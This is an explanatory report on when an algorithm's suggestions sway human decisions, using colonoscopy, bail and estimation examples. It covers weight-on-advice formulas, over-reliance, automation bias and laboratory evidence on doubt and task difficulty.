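# How doubt, many options and unusual cases increase the influence of an algorithm's suggestion on human decisions

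## What it means for an algorithm's suggestion to influence a decision

When an algorithm helps a person decide, it supplies a suggestion, a score or a prediction, and the person makes the final decision. During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and finds a small growth. If it is an adenoma, a type that can develop into cancer, the doctor will usually remove it. Some very small growths of another type, called hyperplastic, can be left in place under strict criteria, as *Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT Model 5.1* explains. A program draws a green box around the growth on the screen and labels it "adenoma" or "non-adenoma". In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had 21 doctors diagnose 504 such growths from video clips, once without the label and once with it. The doctor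 makes the final diagnosis in both cases, but seeing the label may change it.

An algorithm's suggestion may not change people's decisions equally often in every case. It is said to have more influence when the person is unsure, when there are many options, or when the case is unusual. All three claims sound plausible because a person with little to go on has little to weigh against the suggestion. The evidence is strong for personal doubt, mixed for the number of options and divided for unusual cases. Some of this unevenness arises because researchers use the same name for different measures, so the terms need some care.

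### First answer, advice, final answer

Influence is how far the final decision moves towards the advice, compared with what the person would have decided without it. This comparison is hard to make because, if the screen shows "adenoma" and the doctor diagnoses an adenoma, the match alone doesn't show whether the label affected the diagnosis.

Most experiments therefore collect an answer before the advice appears. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person who decides and the advisor can be a human or a machine. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a profile of someone, choose between two predictions about that person and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and pick out the features the explanation highlighted, which shows that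 they have read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on how well people rely on AI and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind.

People who have just given an answer may want to defend it when they then see an algorithm's suggestion. This procedure also differs from a real colonoscopy, where the algorithm's label appears while the doctor is still looking. Reverberi and colleagues showed doctors each clip twice, at least two weeks apart, so that they would not remember their first diagnosis. This deals with the defensiveness, but a doctor may also read the same growth differently on another day.

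For numerical answers the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a stranger's body weight from a photograph and then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds. Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds and then settles on 153. The answer has moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the estimate, so the weight on advice is 0.5. Staying at 143 would give 0, and adopting 163 would give 1.

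The ratio can mislead when the first answer is close to the advice. If the advice is 163, a first guess of 161 and a final guess of 165 give a weight of 2, though the person has barely changed their answer. Logg and colleagues reset values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does the same, and also drops cases where the first answer and the advice are less than five units apart. Averages can mislead too, because a group average of 0.5 may mean that everybody went halfway, or that half the group copied the advice and the other half ignored it.

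When the possible answers are categories, such as "adenoma" and "non-adenoma", a person cannot move partway toward the advice, so researchers use the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the person drops their first answer for the advised one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the name "switch fraction". Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance itself this way, as the probability that a person follows a recommendation given that it differs from their own. If a doctor assesses 100 growths, disagrees with the algorithm's label on 20 and switches on 8 of those, the switch rate is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. The doctor's final answers match the label in 88 cases, which looks like heavy deference, but in 80 of those the doctor's first answer already matched it.

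Dividing the number of switches by the number of disagreements matters a good deal when studying doubt, because people and programs may well disagree more often on hard cases. If disagreements rise from 20 to 40 and switches from 8 to 16, the doctor has changed twice as many answers but is no more open to the program's suggestion, because the rate of switching is still 40%.

### Doubt, difficulty, unpredictability and unusual cases

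The word "uncertain" covers several quite different situations, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

Doubt is a person's low confidence in their own judgement of the case at hand. Experimenters measure it by asking. Reverberi and colleagues had doctors rate their confidence on four levels from "very high" to "very low"; Logg and colleagues asked participants how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. Task difficulty is how often people get this kind of question wrong without help, however confident they are. Doubt and difficulty often rise together, but a growth that most doctors misread with complete confidence is difficult and raises no doubt, while a trainee may doubt their reading of one that nearly everybody gets right. An experiment that adds options has probably also made the task harder, because a blind guess is right half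 the time with two options and only a tenth of the time with ten.

Outcome unpredictability is the part of an outcome that no person or algorithm could foresee from the information available. The type of a growth is already a fact that a laboratory can establish, even if the video does not show enough to settle it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, however, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict the success of business-school applicants, which was scored partly on their jobs two years after graduation. Those jobs depended in part on events that had not yet happened when the applicants applied. Such unpredictability may have the opposite effect to doubt. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later reported, in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, that people are less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes are harder to predict. According to Chicago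 Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people accept a greater risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones.

A case can be unusual for the person, for the algorithm or for both. It is unusual for the person if they have seen few like it, and for the algorithm if there were few like it in the training data, the past cases from which it learned to make predictions. A trainee may never before have seen a type of growth that appears hundreds of times in the training data. Pictures from a new model of camera may look ordinary to an experienced doctor but differ from everything in the training data. A very rare tumour may be unusual for both the doctor and the algorithm.

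Whether extra influence is welcome depends largely on this difference. The label is probably the better guide for the trainee, but it deserves less weight than usual with the new camera. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) reports that a model's predictions on atypical inputs are less accurate and more overconfident, so the program may give no warning that its label is less reliable.

It is hard to measure how unusual a case is for people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) alters pictures, for instance by rotating them or lowering the contrast, and tests whether human accuracy on the altered pictures differs from accuracy on the originals. This gives a usable scale, but it makes unusual cases difficult by definition, so an experiment that used it could not separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

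### When following advice is a mistake

A doctor who relies more on the algorithm's label when unsure about a growth may be right to do so, because the label can be more accurate than the doctor's own judgement in those cases. Whether following the label was a mistake in a particular case depends on whether the doctor's initial judgement or the label was correct. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) classifies cases on that basis.

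| First answer | Advice | If the person keeps the first answer | If the person follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Right | No disagreement to measure | No disagreement to measure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgement was right, or could have been with a proper look. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice for one's own wrong judgement. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer and the advice agree, because it is impossible to tell which of the two the person relied on. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 papers they examined used an older scheme, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance even if the person had already given the same wrong answer.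 Rates of over-reliance from the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

The bottom row of the table causes trouble when there are many options, but little when there are only two, because two wrong answers must then be the same. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI's help. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is wrong, so both get nearly perfect scores for reliance, but one labels 82% of the images correctly and the other 55%, because recognizing that a label is wrong doesn't tell a person which one is right.

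Over-reliance can also rise while decisions get better. Suppose a doctor is unsure about 1,000 growths and would diagnose 60% of them correctly alone, the algorithm's label is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 440 growths, with the label right on 320 and the doctor on 120. If the doctor follows the label in 30% of disagreements, without being able to tell which labels are right, there will be 36 cases of over-reliance, 224 of under-reliance and 660 correct diagnoses. If the doctor follows it in 70%, over-reliance rises to 84 cases, but under-reliance falls to 96 and correct diagnoses rise to 740.

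If the doctor feels sure about 1,000 growths and would be right about 90% of them, the same change of habit lowers the number of correct diagnoses from 870 to 830. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model of this kind to reach the general conclusion that taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. The example depends heavily on the assumption that the doctor's doubt is a fair guide to the doctor's accuracy.

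Counting mistakes by outcome can also classify a sensible strategy as over-reliance. In the unsure cases above, the label is right in about 73% of disagreements. A doctor who cannot tell good labels from bad ones does best to follow the label every time, yet the table will still show 120 cases of over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* recommends judging the person's strategy instead of the outcome. Guo and colleagues do this formally by comparing the person's switch rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They call it over-reliance only when the person's rate is higher. They also distinguish the loss from following advice too often or too rarely overall from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Both losses matter for the claim about doubt, because doubt might increase the influence of advice only where the advice is better, or it might do so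 regardless of the advice's quality.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied it for NASA in the 1990s, using tasks modelled on flying an aircraft. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which students tracked a moving target and watched gauges while an automated aid announced events and recommended actions. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, where they follow the aid without checking or against other evidence. In a colonoscopy, a doctor would make an omission error by overlooking a growth that had no green box around it, and a commission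 error by accepting the algorithm's suggestion of "non-adenoma" when the growth's surface plainly suggested otherwise.

Automation bias does not always produce over-reliance, since a person who never checks the machine is still right whenever the machine is. The concern is the cases where the machine is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. This matters for human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can check, reject or change what an automated system proposes.

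Algorithm aversion means giving the same advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg and colleagues trace this suspicion of algorithms to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 described experts' scepticism towards evidence that statistical formulas predicted better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues later coined the term for forecasters' tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm. They found that one cause is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who shrugs off their own bad choice of route but becomes reluctant to use a GPS that made the same mistake. Later writers have often cited the paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, but Logg and colleagues object that its participants who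 had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than they chose themselves.

Logg and colleagues named the opposite tendency algorithm appreciation. In their experiment on estimating body weight, all participants saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, but those told it came from an algorithm relied on it more than those told it was the average guess of earlier participants. Aversion and appreciation both concern the source of the advice, so neither tells us whether a person relies more on the same algorithm in one case than in another. A doctor who generally distrusts the program may still follow it on the one growth they cannot diagnose, and an average over all 504 growths would hide that.

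## Why a doubtful person should lean on advice, and when that fails

For numerical estimates, a short formula gives the best weight for a doubtful person to put on advice, based on how far off the person's answers and the advice each tend to be. Doubt is a guide only to the person's own errors, so leaning on advice when in doubt can go wrong.

### The best weight on a numerical estimate

Take Logg and colleagues' task again, in which people guess a stranger's weight from a photograph and then see an algorithm's estimate. Square each miss, average the squares, and the result is the error variance. Its square root, in pounds, is the typical error. Suppose that neither the person nor the algorithm guesses too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent, so that the direction of one miss gives no clue to the other. If the person puts weight w on the advice, then

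error variance of the final answer = (1 − w)² × own variance + w² × advice variance

Raising w lets in less of the person's error and more of the algorithm's. The total is smallest at the point where a slight further increase would add as much error as it removes, which is where w × advice variance equals (1 − w) × own variance. Solving for w gives

best weight on advice = own variance ÷ (own variance + advice variance)

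The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this result to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 worked out how to combine pairs of forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) restates the conditions: the forecasts are unbiased, and the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size, so missing by 20 pounds is four times as bad as missing by 10.

If the person and the algorithm both have a typical error of 10 pounds, both variances are 100 and the best weight on the algorithm's estimate is 0.5. The halfway answer has a smaller typical error, about 7 pounds, because some of the errors cancel. If the person's typical error is 20 pounds instead, their variance is 400 and the best weight rises to 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. With that weight, someone who guessed 143 pounds and then saw an estimate of 163 should answer 159.

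Now suppose the stranger is wearing a heavy winter coat, and the algorithm learned from photographs of people in light clothes. The case is unusual for the algorithm, so its typical error rises to 40 pounds. The person sees people in coats every winter, so their typical error stays at 20 pounds. The best weight to put on the algorithm's estimate is now 400 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2, which makes the best answer 147 pounds. The person's typical error is about 18 pounds with that weight, 20 if they ignore the algorithm, and about 32 if they keep to the usual 0.8.

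| Own typical error | Advice typical error | Best weight on advice | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 18 | 32 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.8 | 18 | 18 |

The bottom row describes a case that is unusual for both the person and the algorithm. Each misses by twice as much as in the second row, but the best weight stays at 0.8 because it depends only on the ratio of the two errors. So an unusual case is a reason to trust the algorithm less only when it increases the algorithm's error by a larger factor than the person's.

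People do not need to get the weight exactly right. Under the same assumptions, any weight below twice the best one gives a better answer than deciding alone. With errors of 20 and 10 pounds, that includes every weight up to 1, so even copying the algorithm helps. In the winter coat example, any weight above 0.4 does harm. Someone with a typical error of 20 pounds who always uses a weight of 0.8 gains from the advice until the algorithm's typical error passes about 24 pounds, more than double its usual level, and does worse than deciding alone beyond that point.

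Organizations can also put too much weight on advice by counting it twice. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) considers a case where a person moves their estimate towards a program's answer, and someone then averages the result with that same answer. If the person and the program each have a typical error of 10, moving halfway already gives the best mix. Averaging again raises the program's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 and the typical error from about 7 to about 8.

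People looking at a photograph feel doubt, but they can't see these variances. Even if their doubt tracks their own error perfectly, it gives them only one of the two numbers in the formula. They have to learn the algorithm's variance from experience with it, from published error rates or from a warning on the screen. Experiments covered later in this report suggest that people often fail to adjust when a case is unusual for the algorithm.

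### When the person and the algorithm make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. A bulky coat may lead the person and the algorithm to overestimate together, and two sources that make the same mistakes cannot correct each other. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives the formula that particle physicists use to combine measurements with correlated errors. Call the correlation multiplied by the two typical errors the shared part. Then

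best weight on advice = (own variance − shared part) ÷ (own variance + advice variance − 2 × shared part)

With a correlation of zero, this is the earlier formula. With a correlation of 0.5, and typical errors of 20 for the person and 10 for the algorithm, the shared part is 100 and the best weight rises from 0.8 to 1. In the winter-coat case, the shared part is 400 and the best weight falls from 0.2 to 0. Correlation pushes the best weight towards the more accurate source, and in both examples mixing is no longer better than using that source alone. Correlation also increases the error from habitually using the wrong weight. Someone who keeps using 0.8 on the coat now has a typical error of about 34 pounds.

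When the person and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5 whatever the correlation between their errors, but averaging helps less as that correlation rises. If both have typical errors of 10, averaging reduces the error to 7 when the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 8.7 when the correlation is 0.5.

Once the correlation between the two sources' errors exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger, the less accurate source should get a negative weight. If the coat misleads both the person and the algorithm, and the algorithm more, a high estimate from the algorithm is a sign that the person has also guessed too high. At a correlation of 0.8, someone who guessed 143 and saw 163 should go down to about 136. Hardly anyone would do this, and Lista warns that the correlation must be accurately known before relying on a negative weight.

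Unpredictable outcomes produce correlated errors, because events that nobody could foresee throw both forecasts off by the same amount. Suppose the person and the algorithm have to forecast what the stranger will weigh next year, and chance events add a typical 30 pounds of error to both. The person's typical error grows from 20 to 36 pounds and the algorithm's from 10 to 32, so the algorithm looks hardly better than the person. The best weight on the algorithm's forecast is still 0.8, because no choice of weight can reduce an error that both forecasts share completely. Someone who put the total errors into the simple formula would wrongly use only 0.57. So unpredictability doesn't change the best weight, whereas doubt about one's own judgement raises it. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people use algorithms less when outcomes are harder to predict. This arithmetic doesn't support doing so,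 unless people care more about the chance of a near-perfect forecast than about the average squared error.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) measured how strongly the errors in people's forecasts correlate with those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 may partly reflect the type of question. When an event either happens or doesn't, every forecast short of certainty is too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't, so people and models err in the same direction. Asking the model to reason against the obvious answer lowered the correlations to 0.50 on ForecastBench and −0.34 for the experiments, the only negative correlation among the 12 combinations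 of instruction and task that the researchers tried.

Byun and Wilder also ask what a cautious person can do without knowing how good the algorithm is, which people usually don't know in an unusual case. Their decision-maker assumes only that the advice has some minimum connection with the truth, and wants a rule for using it that cannot do worse than ignoring it. If the person's errors and the algorithm's are independent or negatively correlated, such a rule always exists. If they are positively correlated, it exists only when the shared error is small enough, and the limit rises with the advice's minimum quality and with the share of the person's answers that is noise. In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the unaided person only when the person's error was larger than the algorithm's. A doubtful person can therefore gain more from advice of uncertain quality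 than a confident one, but largely because their own answers are poor. The researchers see this as a move towards automation, with the algorithm replacing the person's judgement more than adding to it.

### Choosing between options

A doctor who must choose one of ten diagnoses can only keep their first answer or switch to the program's. Let p be the doctor's confidence, the probability that the first answer is right, and let a be the program's accuracy. Three assumptions simplify the problem. The doctor considers the other nine diagnoses equally likely, the program is equally likely to suggest any of the wrong diagnoses when it errs, and, for any given true diagnosis, the program's errors are independent of what the doctor has seen.

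Suppose there are n options and the program names a different diagnosis from the doctor's. Before seeing it, the doctor gave that diagnosis a probability of (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1). If it is true, the program had a probability a of naming it. If the doctor's own diagnosis is true, the program has made a mistake, with probability 1 − a, and has landed on this particular wrong answer out of n − 1. Multiplying the probabilities gives the relative support for each:

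for the program's diagnosis: a × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)

for the doctor's diagnosis: p × (1 − a) ÷ (n − 1)

The number of options appears in the same way in both lines, so it cancels out. That leaves a × (1 − p) for the program and p × (1 − a) for the doctor. The program's side is larger exactly when a is greater than p, so the doctor should switch when the program's accuracy is higher than the doctor's confidence.

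Suppose a program is right 70% of the time. For a doctor who is 80% confident, the chance that only the program is right is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance that only the doctor is right is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so if the two disagree, the doctor should keep their own diagnosis. For a doctor who is 40% confident, these chances are 0.42 and 0.12, so the odds are 3.5 to 1 for the program and the doctor should switch. If this second doctor and the program disagree and there are ten possible diagnoses, the program's diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, the doctor's has a 17% chance, and there is a 23% chance that both are wrong.

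In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) derive a general rule for combining the answers of several language models under matching assumptions. With two sources, the rule reduces to following the more accurate one. The result for questions with two options is older. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that each voter's weight should be the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right.

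Under these assumptions, a long list of options should increase the influence of advice only indirectly. It may lower the doctor's confidence, which favours switching, or the program's accuracy, which favours staying. It may also make checking more work. An experiment that adds options and finds more switching therefore doesn't show that people respond to the number of options itself.

The cancellation fails if the doctor's doubt is uneven. A doctor who gives one diagnosis 60% and a second 35%, and has almost ruled out the other eight, should switch if the program names the second, even if the program is right only half the time. If the program's mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, it would rarely name the second diagnosis by mistake. With only two options, a program that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, and the doctor should ignore it. Conversely,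 a doctor may be right to reject a fairly accurate program's suggestion when the doctor has good evidence against it.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more options. If a doctor who is 60% confident hears the same diagnosis from a program that is right 70% of the time, the doctor's confidence should rise to 78% with two options and to 97% with ten. The number of options also matters when several advisers agree with each other but not with the doctor. If a doctor is 80% confident, and two independent programs, each right 60% of the time, both name the same other diagnosis, Ai and colleagues' formula implies that the doctor should keep the original diagnosis with two options but switch with ten. With ten options, two independent programs that are both wrong would seldom pick the same wrong answer. Programs that learned from similar data may well share their mistakes, and then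 their agreement is much weaker evidence.

Doubt matters more when people choose between answers than when they estimate numbers. Averaging two independent estimates at a fixed weight can beat both, but a fixed rule for choosing between two answers usually just reproduces the better source. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a theorem that rules based only on the two sources' overall accuracy cannot in general outperform both. Doing better requires distinguishing the cases where one source is more reliable from those where the other is. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of the cases that feel clear and 40% of those that feel doubtful, with equal numbers of each, while a program is right in 70% of both. The doctor alone scores 60% and the program alone 70%, but a doctor who follows the program only when in doubt scores 75%.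 If the doctor's doubt is unrelated to accuracy, so that the doctor is right in 60% of both groups, the same policy scores 65%, worse than always following the program.

A doctor may also know something that the program does not. Researchers call this a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The case is unusual for the algorithm, but the person has good reason to feel sure, and under the rule they can rightly overrule the algorithm. The rule protects people much less when they are also unsure. If a doctor is 40% confident and the program's accuracy has dropped to 30%, the doctor should keep the first answer, but will switch if they still believe the program is right 70% of the time. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a related danger, the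 "dominance trap", in which people using an algorithm much more accurate than they are may stop correcting the mistakes they could have caught.

### Effort, anchoring and blame

So far we have assumed that the person wants only to be right. People may also follow advice because it saves work, because it was the first answer they saw, or because they fear the consequences of going against it. Doubt can strengthen all of these reasons, so a link between doubt and influence does not show that people are weighing the advice sensibly.

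Accepting an algorithm's suggestion is a quick way to make a decision. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cites research by Todd and Benbasat from the early 1990s showing that decision aids change how much effort each way of deciding takes, and so change how people look for information and use it. Suppose accepting a suggestion gives the right answer 70% of the time, a full check gives it 95% of the time, and a right answer is worth 40 minutes of work. The check is then worth 10 minutes, a quarter of the value of a right answer. If each option takes two minutes to examine, checking four options takes eight minutes and is worthwhile, but checking ten takes 20 minutes and isn't. Having more options can therefore make accepting the suggestion the better choice, even if the person's confidence and the quality of the advice stay the same. Doubt matters too, because a person who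 already knows the answer doesn't need to work it out.

Relying on advice to save effort can be reasonable, but only if the person correctly estimates how accurate the advice is. A full check may be far more valuable in an unusual case, and someone who skips it may never find that out. Staff may also have no real choice about whether to check. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" algorithmic decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise.

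Anchoring is people's tendency to start from the first answer they see or think of and adjust it too little. Suppose the best weight on advice is 0.8 and a person always adjusts half as far as they should. If they make their own guess first, they should move 80% of the way to the advice but move only 40%, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. If they see the advice first, they should move 20% of the way towards their own judgement but move only 10%, which gives the advice a weight of 0.9. If people behave this way, experiments that collect a first answer will understate the influence of a label shown from the start.

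*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two experiments, by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people followed recommendations more closely when they saw them first than when they had already made a provisional judgement. Anchoring also offers a reason why doubt might matter. If people start from the advice and adjust only until they reach an answer that seems plausible, a doubtful person, to whom many answers seem plausible, will stop sooner and stay closer to the advice. This applies only when the advice comes first, because a doubtful person who starts from their own guess would, by the same reasoning, stay close to that guess.

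The explanation from blame starts with a person who has to answer for their mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess model this as a choice between a safe and a risky action, such as a judge's choice between jailing a defendant before trial and releasing them. The judge can make a mistake by jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, or by releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear in court. Say the first mistake has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 3, and call a defendant's chance of causing trouble the risk. The expected loss is 3 × risk for release and 1 × (1 − risk) for jail. They are equal at a risk of 25%, so the judge should release anyone below that level.

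An algorithm now recommends jail. The judge may raise their estimate of the risk in response, as in the calculations above. In the model, a judge who mistakenly releases a defendant against the recommendation also suffers an extra penalty, perhaps an audit or a public outcry. If the penalty is 4, a mistaken release costs the judge 7 instead of 3, and the expected costs of jailing and releasing are equal at a risk of 12.5%. A judge who puts the risk at 20%, after fully taking the recommendation into account, now jails a defendant they would have released without the penalty.

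The extra penalty has no effect on a judge who is certain, because it applies only to mistakes and this judge expects none. A defendant at 2% risk goes free with or without it. The penalty matters most when either decision could easily be wrong, so McLaughlin and Spiess predict larger effects in noisier decisions. In their model, doubt increases the algorithm's influence even if the algorithm is no better than the judge in doubtful cases. The model also implies that a recommendation can make the judge's decisions worse if the penalty is heavy and the algorithm has much less information than the judge. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding a borderline score can sometimes improve decisions, even though it gives the judge less information.

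McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour without an outside penalty, from loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the judge takes the result of following the recommendation as the starting point and counts any loss relative to it double, a mistaken release against advice counts as a loss of 6, and the threshold falls to about 14%. They also consider a fixed penalty for every departure, mistaken or not, such as having to fill in a form. A fixed penalty of 0.5 again moves the threshold to 12.5%, but one above 1 would make the judge follow a recommendation to jail someone they knew to be harmless.

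Some evidence suggests that people do assign blame in this way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports a study led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. According to Penn State, Bernstein's team also found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI, and that telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced perceived liability. These judgements about hypothetical cases make the fear of blame reasonable, but they don't show how much that fear affects a radiologist at work.

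### How to tell the explanations apart

Because every explanation can account for a link between doubt and influence, a test has to vary something else.

| Explanation | Why doubt increases influence | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The person's own answer contains less information | Influence follows the relative accuracy of person and advice, and a suggestion that adds no information has no effect |
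| Effort | There is more left to work out | Influence falls when checking becomes quicker, even if confidence, accuracy and liability stay the same |
| Anchoring | More answers close to the advice seem plausible | Even a number that people know to be random pulls their answers towards it |
| Blame | A mistake, and so a penalty, is more likely | Influence depends on whether others will learn that the person departed from the recommendation |

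Varying whether people see the advice before or after giving their first answer is a weaker test of anchoring than it seems. The effort explanation also predicts that people who answer first will follow the advice less, because they have already done the work. The table therefore uses a random number to test for anchoring, since seeing one doesn't save people any work.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a setting that separates the wish to be accurate from the wish to avoid blame. Judges in Kentucky decided by telephone whether arrested people had to post money to leave jail. Officials could already give them a risk level of low, moderate or high, calculated from a checklist. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release everyone at low or moderate risk without payment. The calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges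 who already knew the risk level no new information about the defendant. Those judges should have become more lenient if following a recommendation shields them from blame when a released defendant offends, but not if recommendations work only by informing.

The judges became more lenient. Release without payment rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Part of that rise might have come from judges who had been ignoring the risk levels, since the new law also required them to consider these. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with none of the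 listed risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

Concern about blame explains these results more easily than information about the defendant does, but there are other possible explanations. The law made plain what the legislature wanted, and judges may have deferred to it without thinking about their own liability. A judge who departed from the recommendation also had to give a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Nobody recorded how sure the judges were, so it is impossible to tell from the Kentucky data whether doubtful judges changed their decisions more than the rest.

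## Laboratory experiments on doubt and difficulty

In a laboratory, unlike in the Kentucky courts, researchers can ask how sure people are before any advice appears, make a question harder without changing the source of the advice, and control whether the advice is right. Experiments show fairly consistently that people take more advice when a question is hard or when they lack confidence in their answer. The evidence is much weaker that they do so only when the advice is good enough to justify it.

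### Harder questions

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, had about 1,500 people estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all three experiments before collecting the data. Each participant saw ten photographs, five easy and five hard, showing between 15 and 5,000 people. Each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. Participants gave an estimate, saw a suggested number and then gave a final estimate. Some read that the number came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people, but the number was the same.

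In the first experiment, which had 530 participants, people put 0.150 more weight on advice for hard photographs than for easy ones, averaged across advice labelled as a crowd's and advice labelled as an algorithm's. Someone whose first guess was 1,000 below the suggestion would therefore move 150 further towards it on a hard photograph. The increase was 0.132 for the crowd's average and 0.168 for the algorithm's number, a difference of 0.036. So about four-fifths of the algorithm's extra influence on hard photographs came from people taking more advice from either source when counting was hard.

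The extra effect of the algorithm label was almost the same in the other two experiments, at 0.038 and 0.037. The effect is small, and each of the three estimates only just reached statistical significance, which may be why other researchers have not found it. Bogert and colleagues note that Logg and colleagues saw no effect of difficulty on algorithm appreciation, and that Abeliuk and colleagues found forecasters relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. The result from Logg and colleagues concerns the difference between algorithmic and human advice, so it doesn't contradict the larger finding that people take more advice of either kind on hard questions.

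Doubt probably explains part of that larger finding. Participants were less confident about hard photographs than easy ones, by more than half a point on a four-point scale. When the researchers added further controls, including initial confidence, the effect of difficulty fell from 0.132 to 0.081. Part of the effect therefore remained among participants who reported the same confidence, though they may still have differed in doubt, because a four-point scale is coarse.

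In the first two experiments the suggestion was always the true number, so participants did best by always adopting it. The third experiment tested whether people could tell good advice from bad by doubling the true number in half of the suggestions. On easy photographs, participants gave the true number about 0.11 more weight than the doubled one when they thought the suggestion came from a crowd, and about 0.15 more when they thought it came from an algorithm. Difficulty reduced this gap by 0.146. Together, these figures suggest that on hard photographs people gave the algorithm's doubled number about as much weight as its true one.

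This makes sense because people can easily tell a picture of 20 people from one of 40, but few can tell a crowd of 2,000 from one of 4,000. The extra influence can do harm when the suggestion is wrong. Someone who guesses 1,500 for a crowd of 2,000 and then moves halfway to the suggestion ends at 1,750 if the suggestion is correct. If the suggestion is 4,000, they end at 2,750, which is further from the truth than their first guess.

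The idea that difficulty makes people more open to advice is older than these experiments. In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006, published in a journal in 2007), Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported that people give advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they receive it automatically or have to seek it out. Later researchers, including Bogert and colleagues, have cited the paper as established evidence, but it is no longer safe to rely on. In November 2024, Moore commented on the paper's page on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors state who collected the data for their joint papers. He believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, says that a replication failed to confirm the results, and is unsure what to think of the paper's claims.

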